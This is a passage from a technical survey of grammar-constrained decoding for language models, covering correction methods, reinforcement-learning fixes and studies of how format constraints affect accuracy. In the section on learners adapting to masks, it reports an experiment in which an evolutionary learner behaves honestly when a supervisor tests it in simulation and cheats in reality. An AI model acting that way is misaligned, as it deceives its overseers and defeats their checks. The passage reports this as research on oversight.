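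The approval example shows why this works. Of 1,000 unconstrained answers, about 700 start with "No", and 7 of those become "No objection". About 300 start with "Yes", and 150 of those become "Yes, with changes". The classifier learns factors of about 0.01 for "No" and 0.5 for "Yes". Multiplying by them reduces the share of "No objection" from 70% to the correct value, about 4.5% (7 of 157).

The main test used Mistral 7B and the 14 bit-operation grammars mentioned earlier. The paper tried three classifiers. A logistic regression and a small neural network used all the inputs, and a second logistic regression used only the next token. The averages below are over the 14 grammars, and lower divergence is better. ASAp is the repeated-sampling method from the previous section, limited here to 100 samples per grammar.

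| Method | Average KL(exact ‖ method) | Grammars where it beat masking | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| masking | 0.165 | – | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 3 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 11 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 12 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 7 | 2.45 |

Both full versions did worse than plain masking on the same two grammars. On one of them, masking had a divergence of 0.016, compared with 0.031 for the logistic regression and 0.075 for the neural network. The neural network was also slightly worse on a third grammar, at 0.008 against 0.006. Masking was already close to exact in all three cases (0.08 or less), so classifier errors could add more distortion than the correction could remove. Measuring the distortion first, using the path weights of some masked outputs, would show whether a correction is worth adding.

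The paper also tested four SQL queries. The logistic regression did better than masking on three. On the fourth, a query about elections and the only one that joined two tables, the logistic regression raised the divergence from 0.251 to 0.375. Looking only at the next token failed badly on a database with columns named `Num_of_Audience` and `NumOfAudience`, because the names don't differ until several tokens in. Four queries are too few to show how often SHIM helps with SQL. Masking took 3.86 seconds per output, the logistic regression took 4.78 and ASAp took about 80.

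SHIM takes at most five minutes to fit and works with context-free grammars, which Ctrl-G cannot handle directly. But SHIM gives the same correction to any two prefixes that share a parser state, lexer state and next token, even if the language model would continue them very differently. The true correction also depends on the prompt, so a classifier fitted on one set of prompts may be wrong for another.

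The classifier also needs valid examples. If both approval answers had to start with a brace of probability 0.001, about 1,000 unconstrained samples would usually contain no valid answer, and the classifier would have nothing to learn. Masked outputs could be used instead. At any prefix, the product of the remaining allowed masses equals the future validity on average, so it could serve as the label, though SHIM doesn't do this.

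### Models that fill in text in any order

For text-diffusion language models, a program can exactly sum the probabilities of all valid outputs at each step. These models start with a row of blanks. At each step the network predicts a token for every blank position at once, and the software keeps some of the predictions and blanks the rest again. Within a step the predictions are independent, so the probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities at each position.

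An ordinary mask fails here because tokens that are each acceptable may not fit together. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both `1.` and `.1` are valid, so a decimal point is acceptable in either position, but sampling the two positions separately can produce `..`, which is not a number.

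Suppose the network gives `1` a probability of 0.6 in the first position and 0.3 in the second, and gives the rest to the point. The four combinations have these probabilities:

| Text | Model's probability | After conditioning on a valid number |
|---|---|---|
| `1.` | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| `11` | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| `.1` | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| `..` | 0.28 | 0 |

With many positions, the software can't list every combination, but it can run the same backward calculation as Ctrl-G over the automaton's states. It doesn't need a hidden Markov model, because the network's own predictions are simple enough. The calculation also gives each token's probability under the constraint. For a `1` in the first position, this probability rises from 0.60 to 0.83 (0.58 + 0.25). Diffusion models keep the predictions with the highest confidence, and Dang and Ermon use these corrected probabilities to choose which ones to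 keep.

Working backwards one position at a time added 114% to the running time. Dang and Ermon therefore choose the automaton's state at the midpoint of the text first, then at the midpoints of both halves in parallel, and so on. This takes 8 rounds for 256 positions, and it reduced the overhead to 4%.

On real user queries from a function-calling benchmark, with calls in JSON, the constraint raised the share of correct calls by the model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding. With random sampling, the share rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, since most of the unconstrained samples were malformed. Accuracy on a number puzzle rose from 53.6% to 100%, but the automaton there accepted only calculations that reached the target, so the constraint itself ruled out wrong answers. On math word problems, where the constraint covered only the notation of expressions, accuracy with greedy decoding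 hardly changed.

The conditioning is exact within one step but doesn't account for how the network's predictions will change in the next. Dang and Ermon say that sampling exactly from the model's distribution over valid finished texts is still intractable. The final odds can therefore still differ from that distribution, as they do with a left-to-right mask. The paper reports accuracy rather than divergence. The method also handles only finite automata, not context-free grammars.

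### Training the model under the mask

GrammarRL, the method from Tuccio and colleagues, changes the language model itself through reinforcement learning. The model generates outputs, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For each input, GrammarRL samples three outputs under the grammar mask and adds the best one from a beam search. Training requires inputs but no correct answers.

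A frozen copy of the original model scores each output without the mask. One part of the reward, the direct reward, is the output's average log-probability per token given the input. Each output's total reward is then compared with the average for the other three outputs.

In the approval example, take a group with three answers of "No objection" and one of "Yes, with changes", and use only the direct reward:

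$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\log 0.7 + \log 0.01) \approx -2.48, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(\log 0.3 + \log 0.5) \approx -0.95$$

Compared with the average score of the other outputs, "Yes, with changes" scores 1.53 higher and each "No objection" scores 0.51 lower. The update applies this difference to every token in the output, including the first, so "Yes" becomes more likely as an opening and "No" less likely, even though "No" was the more probable word and the mask allowed it. A reward for each token separately would have favoured "No". After enough updates, greedy decoding under the mask avoids the bad opening without any search.

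In one example from Tuccio and colleagues, a model translates English into sign-language glosses, which are written labels for signs. The untrained model gave `THE` a probability of 0.82 as the first token. The grammar had no gloss `THE`, only longer ones beginning with those letters, so the mask forced the output to continue as `THEREFORE-DESC`. Beam search avoided this but replaced three content words with the generic gloss `X`. The model gave this output almost the same probability as the correct translation, so the direct reward was nearly the same for both.

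GrammarRL therefore also uses a reverse reward, which is the frozen model's average log-probability for the original input, given only the output. A translation full of `X` scores low because it makes the input hard to reconstruct. Each reward caused a different problem when used alone. On a task that involved extracting names into a form, the one-billion-parameter model left 8.6% of the fields that needed a name empty before training, 23.7% after training on the direct reward, and 2.1% after training on the reverse reward. However, the F1 score was lower with the reverse reward than with the direct reward, probably because the model filled fields with wrong names.

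With both rewards, greedy decoding improved in all nine settings, by 9.8 points on average:

| Task | Model size | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign-language glosses | 1B | 0.342 | 0.570 |
| | 3B | 0.628 | 0.686 |
| | 8B | 0.611 | 0.754 |
| classifying abstracts | 1B | 0.384 | 0.394 |
| | 3B | 0.442 | 0.492 |
| | 8B | 0.478 | 0.560 |
| finding names | 1B | 0.435 | 0.578 |
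| | 3B | 0.681 | 0.812 |
| | 8B | 0.752 | 0.787 |

On names, beam search with the untrained model still did better at every size.

I would not read all of the improvement as a repair of the mask's distortion.

Of the two rewards, the direct one relates to that distortion. Used alone, it improved seven of the nine settings and made two worse. The reverse reward adds information about whether the output reflects the input. On abstracts, the 8B model did best with the reverse reward alone, scoring 0.622.

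GrammarRL pushes the model towards the highest-scoring outputs, with a small penalty for moving away from the original model, so it also doesn't aim for the exact conditional distribution. In the approval example, enough training would make "No objection" rarer than the exact 4.5%. This suits programs that need a single good answer, but not those that need varied test data. Each training run took 5 to 18 hours on one GPU, and a new grammar requires a new run.

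### Truncation during reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models for reasoning and general tasks, often without a grammar. Top-k or nucleus sampling during that training still applies a mask, which can cause problems if the training software doesn't account for it.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. A nucleus threshold of 0.9 keeps the first two, and the sampler draws them with probabilities of 0.63 and 0.37. The training software usually recomputes probabilities from the full softmax, which gives 0.60 and 0.35. Dividing the full probability by the sampled one gives a ratio of 0.95 for either token. The ratios multiply over the whole output to give the path weight, which is about 0.006 after 100 such tokens. Training methods use these ratios to correct for small changes in the model between sampling and updating, but here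 their product is far from 1 before the model has changed.

The third token causes a further problem. When an output scores badly, the update lowers the probability of its tokens, and the softmax passes the difference to all the others, including those outside the nucleus. The sampler never draws these, so no bad score lowers their probability again. This may explain a result that *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) cites from the contributors to a Hugging Face training library. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 300 steps, once with truncation and once without. The entropy of its predictions ended at 3.63 with truncation and 0.69 without. The truncated run already used ratios against the truncated distribution, so those ratios did not prevent the drift.

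The remedy is to save the sampler's mask and apply it again in training. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes this as setting the logits of all tokens outside the saved nucleus to minus infinity before the trainer's softmax. In the example, the trainer then also computes probabilities of 0.63 and 0.37, and the update does not change the third token's logit. In the Hugging Face runs, rescaling over the kept tokens lowered the entropy to 0.54.

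DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, used this remedy. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a set of notes on the model's technical report, calls it "Keep Sampling Mask". The developers saved the top-k and nucleus masks used in sampling and applied them again in training. *Stale but Stable* reports that another model, MAI-Thinking-1, used the same method, but its own experiments turned truncation off. That is easier, but the sampler then draws some tokens from the unreliable tail.

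An early method from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) had already trained with a nucleus mask, taken from an occasionally updated copy of the model. Most developers now seem to avoid the mismatch. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift* surveyed training software and published recipes and found that, of the 55 entries that disclosed their sampler, 7 trained with an uncorrected mismatch.

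How to train with a grammar mask depends on what the model should learn. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) describes a dialogue system that picks a strategy from a fixed list of labels. Its training computes the old and new probabilities of a label over the permitted labels only, and leaves out forced formatting tokens. The model therefore learns which label to choose, but not how to follow the format without the mask.

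GrammarRL samples under the mask but deliberately trains on unmasked probabilities. An output's unmasked probability is its masked probability times its path weight, so raising the unmasked probability can raise either factor or both. A higher path weight means the mask has to force the model less to produce that output. However, the update no longer follows the exact gradient of the average reward under the mask.

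### When a learner adapts to a mask

The learning rule determines whether training under a mask teaches a model to avoid bad openings. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies the general case, in which something alters a learner's chosen action before it takes effect. One of its examples removes the forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest, as masked sampling does.

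They compared several learning rules, and the approval example shows how the rules differ. Suppose a plain "No" earns a reward of 1, "Yes, with changes" earns 0.6 and "No objection" earns 0.

- A method that searches directly for the highest total reward considers only what actually happens. It finds that starting with "No" earns 0 and learns to start with "Yes".
- Q-learning rates an action by the best action that could follow it, whether or not the mask permits that action. It rates "No" at 1, as if the output could stop there, and keeps choosing it.
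- Sarsa rates an action by a next action drawn from the learner's policy. If the software draws that action before the mask, Sarsa ignores the mask as Q-learning does. If it uses the action that was really carried out, Sarsa learns that "No" leads to a bad ending. It still ignores the mask's effect on the choice it is making at that moment.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the behaviour that would be best without any modification. The proof requires the learner to experience every action in every situation repeatedly. A permanent mask prevents this because a forbidden token never appears, so the learner can't discover what reward it would have received. The result applies more directly to interventions that happen only some of the time.

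GrammarRL scores complete outputs produced under the mask, so it is closest to the direct search for reward. Its results fit the prediction that such a learner adapts. Developers want this adaptation when the mask enforces a file format, but they may not want it when the mask enforces a safety restriction.

In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, a learner could do a task in reality or in a simulation, and could do it honestly or exploit a flaw for more reward. If it chose reality, a supervisor first tested its behaviour in the simulation and stopped it if it cheated there. Q-learning cheated in both places, and the supervisor caught it every time. In all 100 training runs, an evolutionary method that maximised total reward learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in reality, and it earned the most reward. Langlois and Everitt consider the learners that ignored the supervisor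 arguably preferable, because their cheating was plain to see.

Adapting to a mask also makes the model specific to that mask. Suppose a schema turns every "No" into "No objection", and the model learns to open with "Yes" instead. It may keep doing so after a developer adds a plain "No" to the permitted answers.

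## Whether constraints make answers worse

Most developers apply a mask to an existing model rather than training one for their grammar, and they want to know whether the mask makes answers less accurate. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 math problems in free text and 60 in JSON under a mask. Three things changed between the two tests. The prompt now asks for JSON, which may change how the model works through a problem even if nothing enforces the format. The mask has removed tokens. And a program now reads the answer from a JSON field, so a correct answer that it can't parse counts as wrong. Only a comparison that keeps the prompt and the grading fixed can show how much of the 20-point loss comes from the mask.

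### The dispute of 2024

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free text with three ways of getting a structured answer: asking for a format in the prompt, using a provider's JSON mode, and making a second request to convert a free-text answer. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. On reasoning tasks, JSON mode usually did worst, while converted answers scored almost the same as free text. They concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more.

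One of the largest losses was on Last Letter, a task that involves joining the last letters of four names. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the `answer` field before the `reason` field in every response. It therefore answered before working through the problem, which would hurt in any format.

Tam and colleagues argued that parsing errors did not explain the losses. Only 0.15% of Llama 3 8B's JSON answers on Last Letter had parsing errors, yet the model scored 38 points lower than in free text. Their argument is less convincing for Claude 3 Haiku on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Its score fell from 87% when the prompt only asked for JSON to 23% when the prompt also gave a schema. The paper reports parsing errors in 60% of the model's JSON answers on that benchmark, so much of the drop may come from grading.

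On classification tasks, JSON mode matched free text and sometimes beat it, probably because it left the model fewer ways to give an unusable label. The paper also includes one test of a strict schema mask, with GPT-4o-mini:

| Task | Free text | Format in prompt only | JSON mode | Schema mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Shuffled Objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
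| Last Letter | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The schema mask did better than the format request alone on all three tasks. The differences are no larger than the variation between prompts, which reached several points, but they do not support the idea that the mask causes the harm.

*Say What You Mean*, by Kurt, is a reply from dottxt, a company that develops software for constrained decoding. Kurt found that one of the JSON-mode prompts for Llama 3 8B told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt also regraded one set of the model's recorded free-text answers. A strict text pattern marked 35% of them correct, while the language model that Tam and colleagues used as a grader marked 57% of the same answers correct and a looser set of patterns marked 61%.

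With a new prompt that showed the schema and a proper example, Kurt measured 73% on Last Letter without a mask and 77% with one. In the other reruns, structured answers scored 78% on GSM8K, against 77% for unstructured answers, and 44% on Shuffled Objects, against 41%. The four-point gain on Last Letter is six of its 150 questions, and the mask hinted at the answer by requiring exactly four capital letters. The reruns show that better prompts could avoid the original losses, but they are weak evidence that a mask improves reasoning.

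*The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* reran the comparison on Google's model. On the Shuffled Objects task, the model scored 97% in free text and 86% with a JSON schema.

### Varying the prompt and the mask separately

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) designed an experiment to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of the mask. They gave each model a task with no format request, with a format request, and with the same request plus a mask. The requests included the grammar, a few examples, or both. They left out the fourth combination, a mask without a format request, because it produced incoherent text.

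The experiments covered six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four models available only through an API. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, each with a place for reasoning followed by a place for the answer. The tasks were 500 competition math problems (MATH-500), 198 GPQA science questions, 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and 500 writing assignments.

For the open-weight models, the three reasoning tasks and four formats give 72 combinations. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39:

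| Source of the effect | Combinations |
|---|---|
| format request only | 24 |
| format request and mask | 12 |
| mask only | 3 |

On average, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% with the format request alone, and 55.7% with the mask added. The mask raised the share of outputs in the correct format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

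The mask looks less harmful in the counts than in the averages. A test on a few hundred questions often misses an effect of one or two points, so a combination without a significant mask effect may still have a small one. On average, the mask accounts for 1.6 of the 5.5 points lost, or nearly 30%.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a format request makes answers worse by changing how much the model writes. Structured outputs were shorter than free ones in 71% of about 110,000 pairs, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Where the format shortened or lengthened the output most, a correct free-text answer became wrong in structured form more than 40% of the time. This is only a correlation, and a model that is failing for another reason may also write unusually little or much. But the pattern was nearly identical with and without a mask, so the mask is unlikely to be its cause.

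Asking for LaTeX also lowered the judged quality of the models' writing, from 56.7 to 49.9 for Qwen3 32B and from 51.5 to 37.8 for Qwen3 8B. The losses were similar in size when the judge saw the text without markup, so the judge was not just reacting to LaTeX commands.

### Where the mask did cost accuracy

The average hides larger losses on MATH-500. These are the results in JSON:

| Model | Free text | Change with format request | Change with request and mask |
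|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 84.4% | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.0% | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5% | −6.3 | −9.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4% | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7% | −1.0 | −0.9 |

The average loss is 6.6 points without the mask and 11.0 with it. Part of the difference may come from mathematical notation. JSON allows only a few characters after a backslash inside a string, so a mask blocks a LaTeX command such as `\sqrt` unless the model doubles the backslash. Without the mask, the model can write the command as usual, and a lenient grader will still find the answer. The study's XML grammar similarly excluded `<` and `>` from the reasoning, so under the mask a model could not write "y > 0". Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, a looser XML grammar would recover some of the loss.

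GPT-5.4-nano lost much more, but only outside JSON. On MATH-500 it gained 2.2 points with a JSON mask and lost 59.4 with an XML mask. When the prompt asked for XML without a mask, it lost only 2.7. Under the XML mask it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field. On one XML prompt it scored 29.5%, while its predecessor GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output mainly in JSON.

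A mask by itself only redistributes the probability of the invalid outputs, $1 - Z$, so with the same prompt and grading method it can't change accuracy by more than $1 - Z$. The XML mask lowered GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy by about 57 points more than the prompt did. So either more than half of the model's unmasked outputs broke the grammar, or OpenAI's service changed something besides the mask.

The other two recent API models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, did no worse on average with either a format request or a JSON mask. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano did better on the logic puzzles when the prompt asked for a format. In a manual check, most of their free-text failures were reasoning errors, so the reasoning field seems to have helped them work more carefully. Some gains among the open-weight models have a simpler cause. OLMo 3.1 32B, for example, guessed without reasoning on 16%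 of the puzzles in free text, and the required reasoning field prevented that.

### Answering first and formatting afterwards

Lee and colleagues also had the models answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format in a second request. Compared with a single request, this improved accuracy significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. In one JSON setup on MATH-500, Qwen3 32B under a mask scored 10.6 points below free text with one request, but 1.4 points above it with two, when the mask applied only after the reasoning was finished.

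After conversion, several models scored above their own free-text results, although converting an answer should not improve it. Qwen3 8B, for example, gained 7 points on the science questions. The second request may have given the model another chance to complete or correct its answer, so the recovery may overstate how much of the original loss came from the format. Conversion can also fail, as it did when the second request showed Qwen3 8B only a LaTeX grammar, with no examples, and its score on the puzzles fell 36 points below free text.

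Another remedy, letting the model write a hidden reasoning trace before its visible output, improved 43 combinations and worsened 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. With the trace, Qwen3 32B's average structured score was within about a point of its free-text score on all three reasoning tasks. The trace did not help with writing, but the two-step method did. That method reduced the quality lost to LaTeX from 6.8 points to 0.5 for Qwen3 32B and from 13.7 to 6.1 for Qwen3 8B, though it used roughly twice as many tokens.

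### How grading can reverse the result

Lee and colleagues first used a program to extract the answers to MATH-500 and found an average accuracy loss of 10.1 points. The loss fell to 6.6 points when a language model judged the answers instead, so about a third of the apparent loss came from correct answers that the program had not recognised. This problem was worst in Markdown, where the judge accepted 10.5% of all answers after the program had rejected them, compared with 3.3% in free text.

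Their final scores use lenient grading, which counts a correct answer even if the output breaks the format. Strict grading would also require a valid format. Lee and colleagues found that models that followed the format lost as much accuracy as those that didn't. If valid and invalid outputs were correct equally often, strict accuracy would be about 32% without a mask (0.557 valid × 0.573 correct) and 51% with one (0.922 valid × 0.557 correct). The mask would then raise accuracy by about 19 points under strict grading, though it slightly lowers accuracy under lenient grading.

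Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, report the most extreme case. They asked GPT-4o to solve the GSM8K problems and reply with a JSON object. It solved 95.7% but scored 0%, because it put every object inside a Markdown code fence (lines of three backticks that mark a block of code). Gemma 2 9B solved 88.4% and also scored 0%. A program reading these replies could remove the fence with a line or two of code.

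The team used another language model to study such failures and rewrite the prompt, for example by forbidding fences. In the table, the first column of scores counts correct answers in any form, and the others count only those in valid JSON:

| Model | Free text | Mask, no system prompt | Mask, short prompt | Rewritten prompt, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9% | 52.5% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
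| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% | 15.3% | 22.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.1% | 32.8% | 46.9% | 85.8% |

The masked runs did very badly here, but neither of their prompts gave explicit instructions about the format. This is close to the condition that Lee and colleagues left out because it produced incoherent text. With no system prompt, 52.4% of Gemma's masked outputs were exact duplicates. Galeone and colleagues did not combine the rewritten prompt with a mask, so their results don't show that a good prompt works better without one. They also ran each masked setup only once, on one benchmark.

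In *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), Nguyen and colleagues masked the output of the same Gemma model on the same benchmark, but their prompt described the JSON object, and the model scored 86.7%. The two studies also used different software and token limits, but the most likely reason for most of the gap is that the other study's prompt didn't ask for the format.

### Testing the proof that masking does no harm

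Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a mask cannot lower accuracy if it permits the correct answer and the grader accepts only exact matches. Their proof compares one masked answer with one unmasked answer, given the same prompt and the same preceding reasoning. The result follows from the path-weight identity, by which a mask never makes a valid output less likely than in one unconstrained draw.

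The proof is sound, but it holds even when the mask badly distorts the distribution. Suppose that "Yes, with changes" is the correct answer in the approval example. The proof compares one unmasked draw with one masked draw, and the mask doubles the accuracy from 15% to 30%. The other 70% of masked answers are "No objection", but this doesn't lower the score because strict grading already counted the invalid answers as wrong. A developer who can keep redrawing without the mask until the answer is valid would get the correct one 95.5% of the time, compared with 30% with the mask.

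Lenient grading also removes the guarantee. A model might give the correct answer inside a code fence 90% of the time, but be correct only 60% of the time when a mask forbids the fence. The mask then raises the score from 0% to 60% under a strict grader, which rejects fenced answers, but lowers it from 90% to 60% under a lenient grader, which accepts them.

Strict grading also fixes much of the result in advance. Nguyen and colleagues ran most of their tests with greedy decoding. If the unmasked output is valid, an exact mask never removes a token the model would have picked, so the masked output is identical. If the unmasked output is invalid, it scores zero. A mask over the whole output, as in their JSON runs, therefore can't lower the score on any question. Their finding that masks always matched or beat unmasked decoding in these runs follows from the setup, so it is weak evidence about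 reasoning.

The largest gains from the format mask alone came where the grader couldn't read the unmasked outputs. Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K in JSON rose from 0% to 86.7%, but the parser had accepted only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs. Nguyen and colleagues defend the strict rule because the prompt asked for a bare JSON object, and they say developers willing to accept a code fence should write a schema that allows one. This is a reasonable standard for usable output. By contrast, Qwen3 8B already followed the format on Last Letter, and it scored 75.6% with and without the mask.

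The proof also does not settle whether a model should reason inside JSON, since doing so changes the prompt. On Last Letter, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside a masked JSON object, and 71.0% when it reasoned freely and the mask applied only to the final answer.

### What a constraint can add to the answer

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes only the structure. A validity constraint also excludes impossible answers, for example by requiring a whole number from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint controls part of the model's reasoning, for example by making it start with "Let's think step by step".

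On Last Letter, the validity constraint required exactly four letters. The models reasoned freely and then gave the answer in JSON:

| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

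Llama's gain of 17.4 points is the largest from a validity constraint in the study. In one case, a model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". The constraint required a fourth letter, and the model produced "oyaa". In another case, the constraint removed the spaces from "h e n e", which a more tolerant grader could have ignored. The score was already 68.7% when a larger model, Qwen3 32B, extracted the answers from Llama's free reasoning without a mask. A second request can therefore provide most of the benefit, though a mask takes less computation. The validity constraint added only one point for the largest model, which made fewer such mistakes.

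A constraint that excludes the natural answer makes results worse, as the proof's assumption implies. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews as positive or negative but allowed only substitute labels such as "Good" or "Disappointing". Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%, but was 94.8% with a mask that allowed the two original labels. Reasoning constraints gave mixed results. The fixed opening usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5 4B's score by 6.6 points on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

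A schema cannot fix some errors. In the tests from *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, the masks corrected every value of the wrong type but did not fix failures on tasks that needed several function calls in sequence.

### Long schemas and token limits

A format request can cost far more than 3.9 points. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used a long prompt that asked for a restatement of the problem, the known values, an approach and checked steps, all in a nested JSON object. As a control, a second prompt asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The study did not test grammar masks. On 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection, the average scores were:

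| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The prose control shows that the extra instructions explain only part of the loss. For Haiku, most of the rest came from the 2,048-token limit, which cut off 49% of its JSON answers. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0%, less than five points below free text. GPT-4o-mini never reached the 2,048-token limit, and raising the limit did not help.

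Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same Haiku model, but they used a simple schema and allowed 8,192 tokens. Fan also found no loss with a simple schema. In that batch, Haiku scored 90.3% in JSON and 86.0% in free text. The length of the schema and the token limit account for most of the apparent disagreement between these results and Lee's.

Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, so a format does harm only when the task is already hard for the model. On GSM8K, which was easy for all four models, JSON changed accuracy by at most four points. On problems that both Claude models solved, Haiku used a median of 665 tokens and Sonnet 94, which may be why Sonnet had capacity left for the schema. However, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% in a later rerun with the long schema, compared with 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in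 Anthropic's service, since the other conditions stayed stable. If that is wrong, the long schema can lower Sonnet's accuracy too.

Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026), which found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The share was lower in the Format Tax experiment, where 33 of 72 combinations showed no significant effect. Such counts depend on the difficulty of the tasks and the number of questions, and finding no effect in a small test does not prove that the format is harmless.

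### What small open models can show about leading ones

In the studies that hold the prompt fixed, the mask usually matters less than the format request. Lee and colleagues and Fan agree that most of the loss disappears if the model reasons before it formats, but they explain the loss differently. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o-mini wrote more tokens in JSON than in free text (852 against 752) and still lost 26 points, so a shorter output can't be the whole reason. But some of those tokens went into repeated fields, so the working itself may still have been shorter.

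Small open models are best for separating the causes, because a researcher can run the same weights on the same prompt with and without a mask, and record how much probability the model gives to the allowed tokens at each step. An API provider may add its own instructions to the prompt when a developer switches on a schema, as Anthropic does.

The size of the effect is harder to generalize to a leading model. Without a mask, the open-weight models Lee and colleagues tested followed the requested format only 56% of the time, so the mask could change many of their answers. If a leading model follows a format 99% of the time, the mask can lower its score by at most one percentage point on the same prompt. That limit doesn't apply to any drop caused by requesting the format, which a developer has to measure separately.

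The strongest model in these studies was Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken. On 133 AIME problems, Fan measured 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems that could be chance (p = 0.09). With extended thinking, the JSON score was 94.7%. A loss of a few points on very hard problems is therefore plausible for a leading model, but nobody has established it, and Fan did not use a mask.

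## Choosing the prompt, the schema and the point where the constraint starts

Some of the accuracy losses in the previous section came from making models reason and follow a format at the same time. A developer can separate these tasks by starting the mask only after the model has finished reasoning.

### What a model can't compute in one token

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, runs a fixed number of layers for each token. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that some grammars limit what a model can work out. Suppose the question is whether a driver can get from one town to another on a map of one-way roads, and the grammar allows only `yes` or `no`. The model has to answer with its first token, so it gets one pass through its layers however large the map is.

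Banerjee and colleagues prove that a model constrained to a grammar with a finite number of outputs can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Complexity theorists widely believe that the road problem lies outside this class. The limit disappears if the model can write intermediate steps, because for any step-by-step algorithm there is a transformer that can carry out $t$ steps by writing about $t$ tokens. Banerjee and colleagues therefore extend the grammar so that the model reasons first and then answers in the original format.

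The limit comes from the lack of room to reason, not from the mask, so it also applies to a model that answers in one word because the prompt told it to. The proof doesn't cover a JSON schema with a free-text `reasoning` field, because that schema permits infinitely many outputs. The proof is a good reason to leave room for reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning should go inside the JSON or before it.

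### Switching the mask on partway

In the decoding method also called CRANE, the prompt tells the model to put mathematical expressions between `<<` and `>>`. The software starts enforcing the grammar when `<<` appears and stops at `>>`, so one answer can switch between free and constrained text several times.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems that have variables in place of numbers and formulas as answers. Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored 29% when it wrote the formula at once under a mask, 29% when it reasoned freely without a mask, and 38% with CRANE. The average lengths were 27, 155 and 159 tokens, so reasoning accounted for nearly all of the extra length. CRANE scored 2 to 10 points above free reasoning for all nine models. It doesn't guarantee the format, because nothing forces the model to write `<<`. Between 88% and 100% of its formulas were well-formed.

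A simpler design switches only once, at a trigger token. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, an earlier paper from the group behind *Constrained Decoding*, tried two versions. In one, the mask starts when the model picks either `{` or the end token. In the other, only the end token starts it. The software discards that token and makes the model write a short JSON object after its reasoning. The table gives results for Qwen3.5 9B, averaged over nine prompts:

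| Method | GSM8K | Last Letter | Shuffled Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| free text, answer found by a text pattern | 89.9% | 85.9% | 80.3% |
| mask from the first token | 85.7% | 77.0% | 92.7% |
| free text, answer extracted by a larger model | 92.1% | 86.8% | 94.9% |
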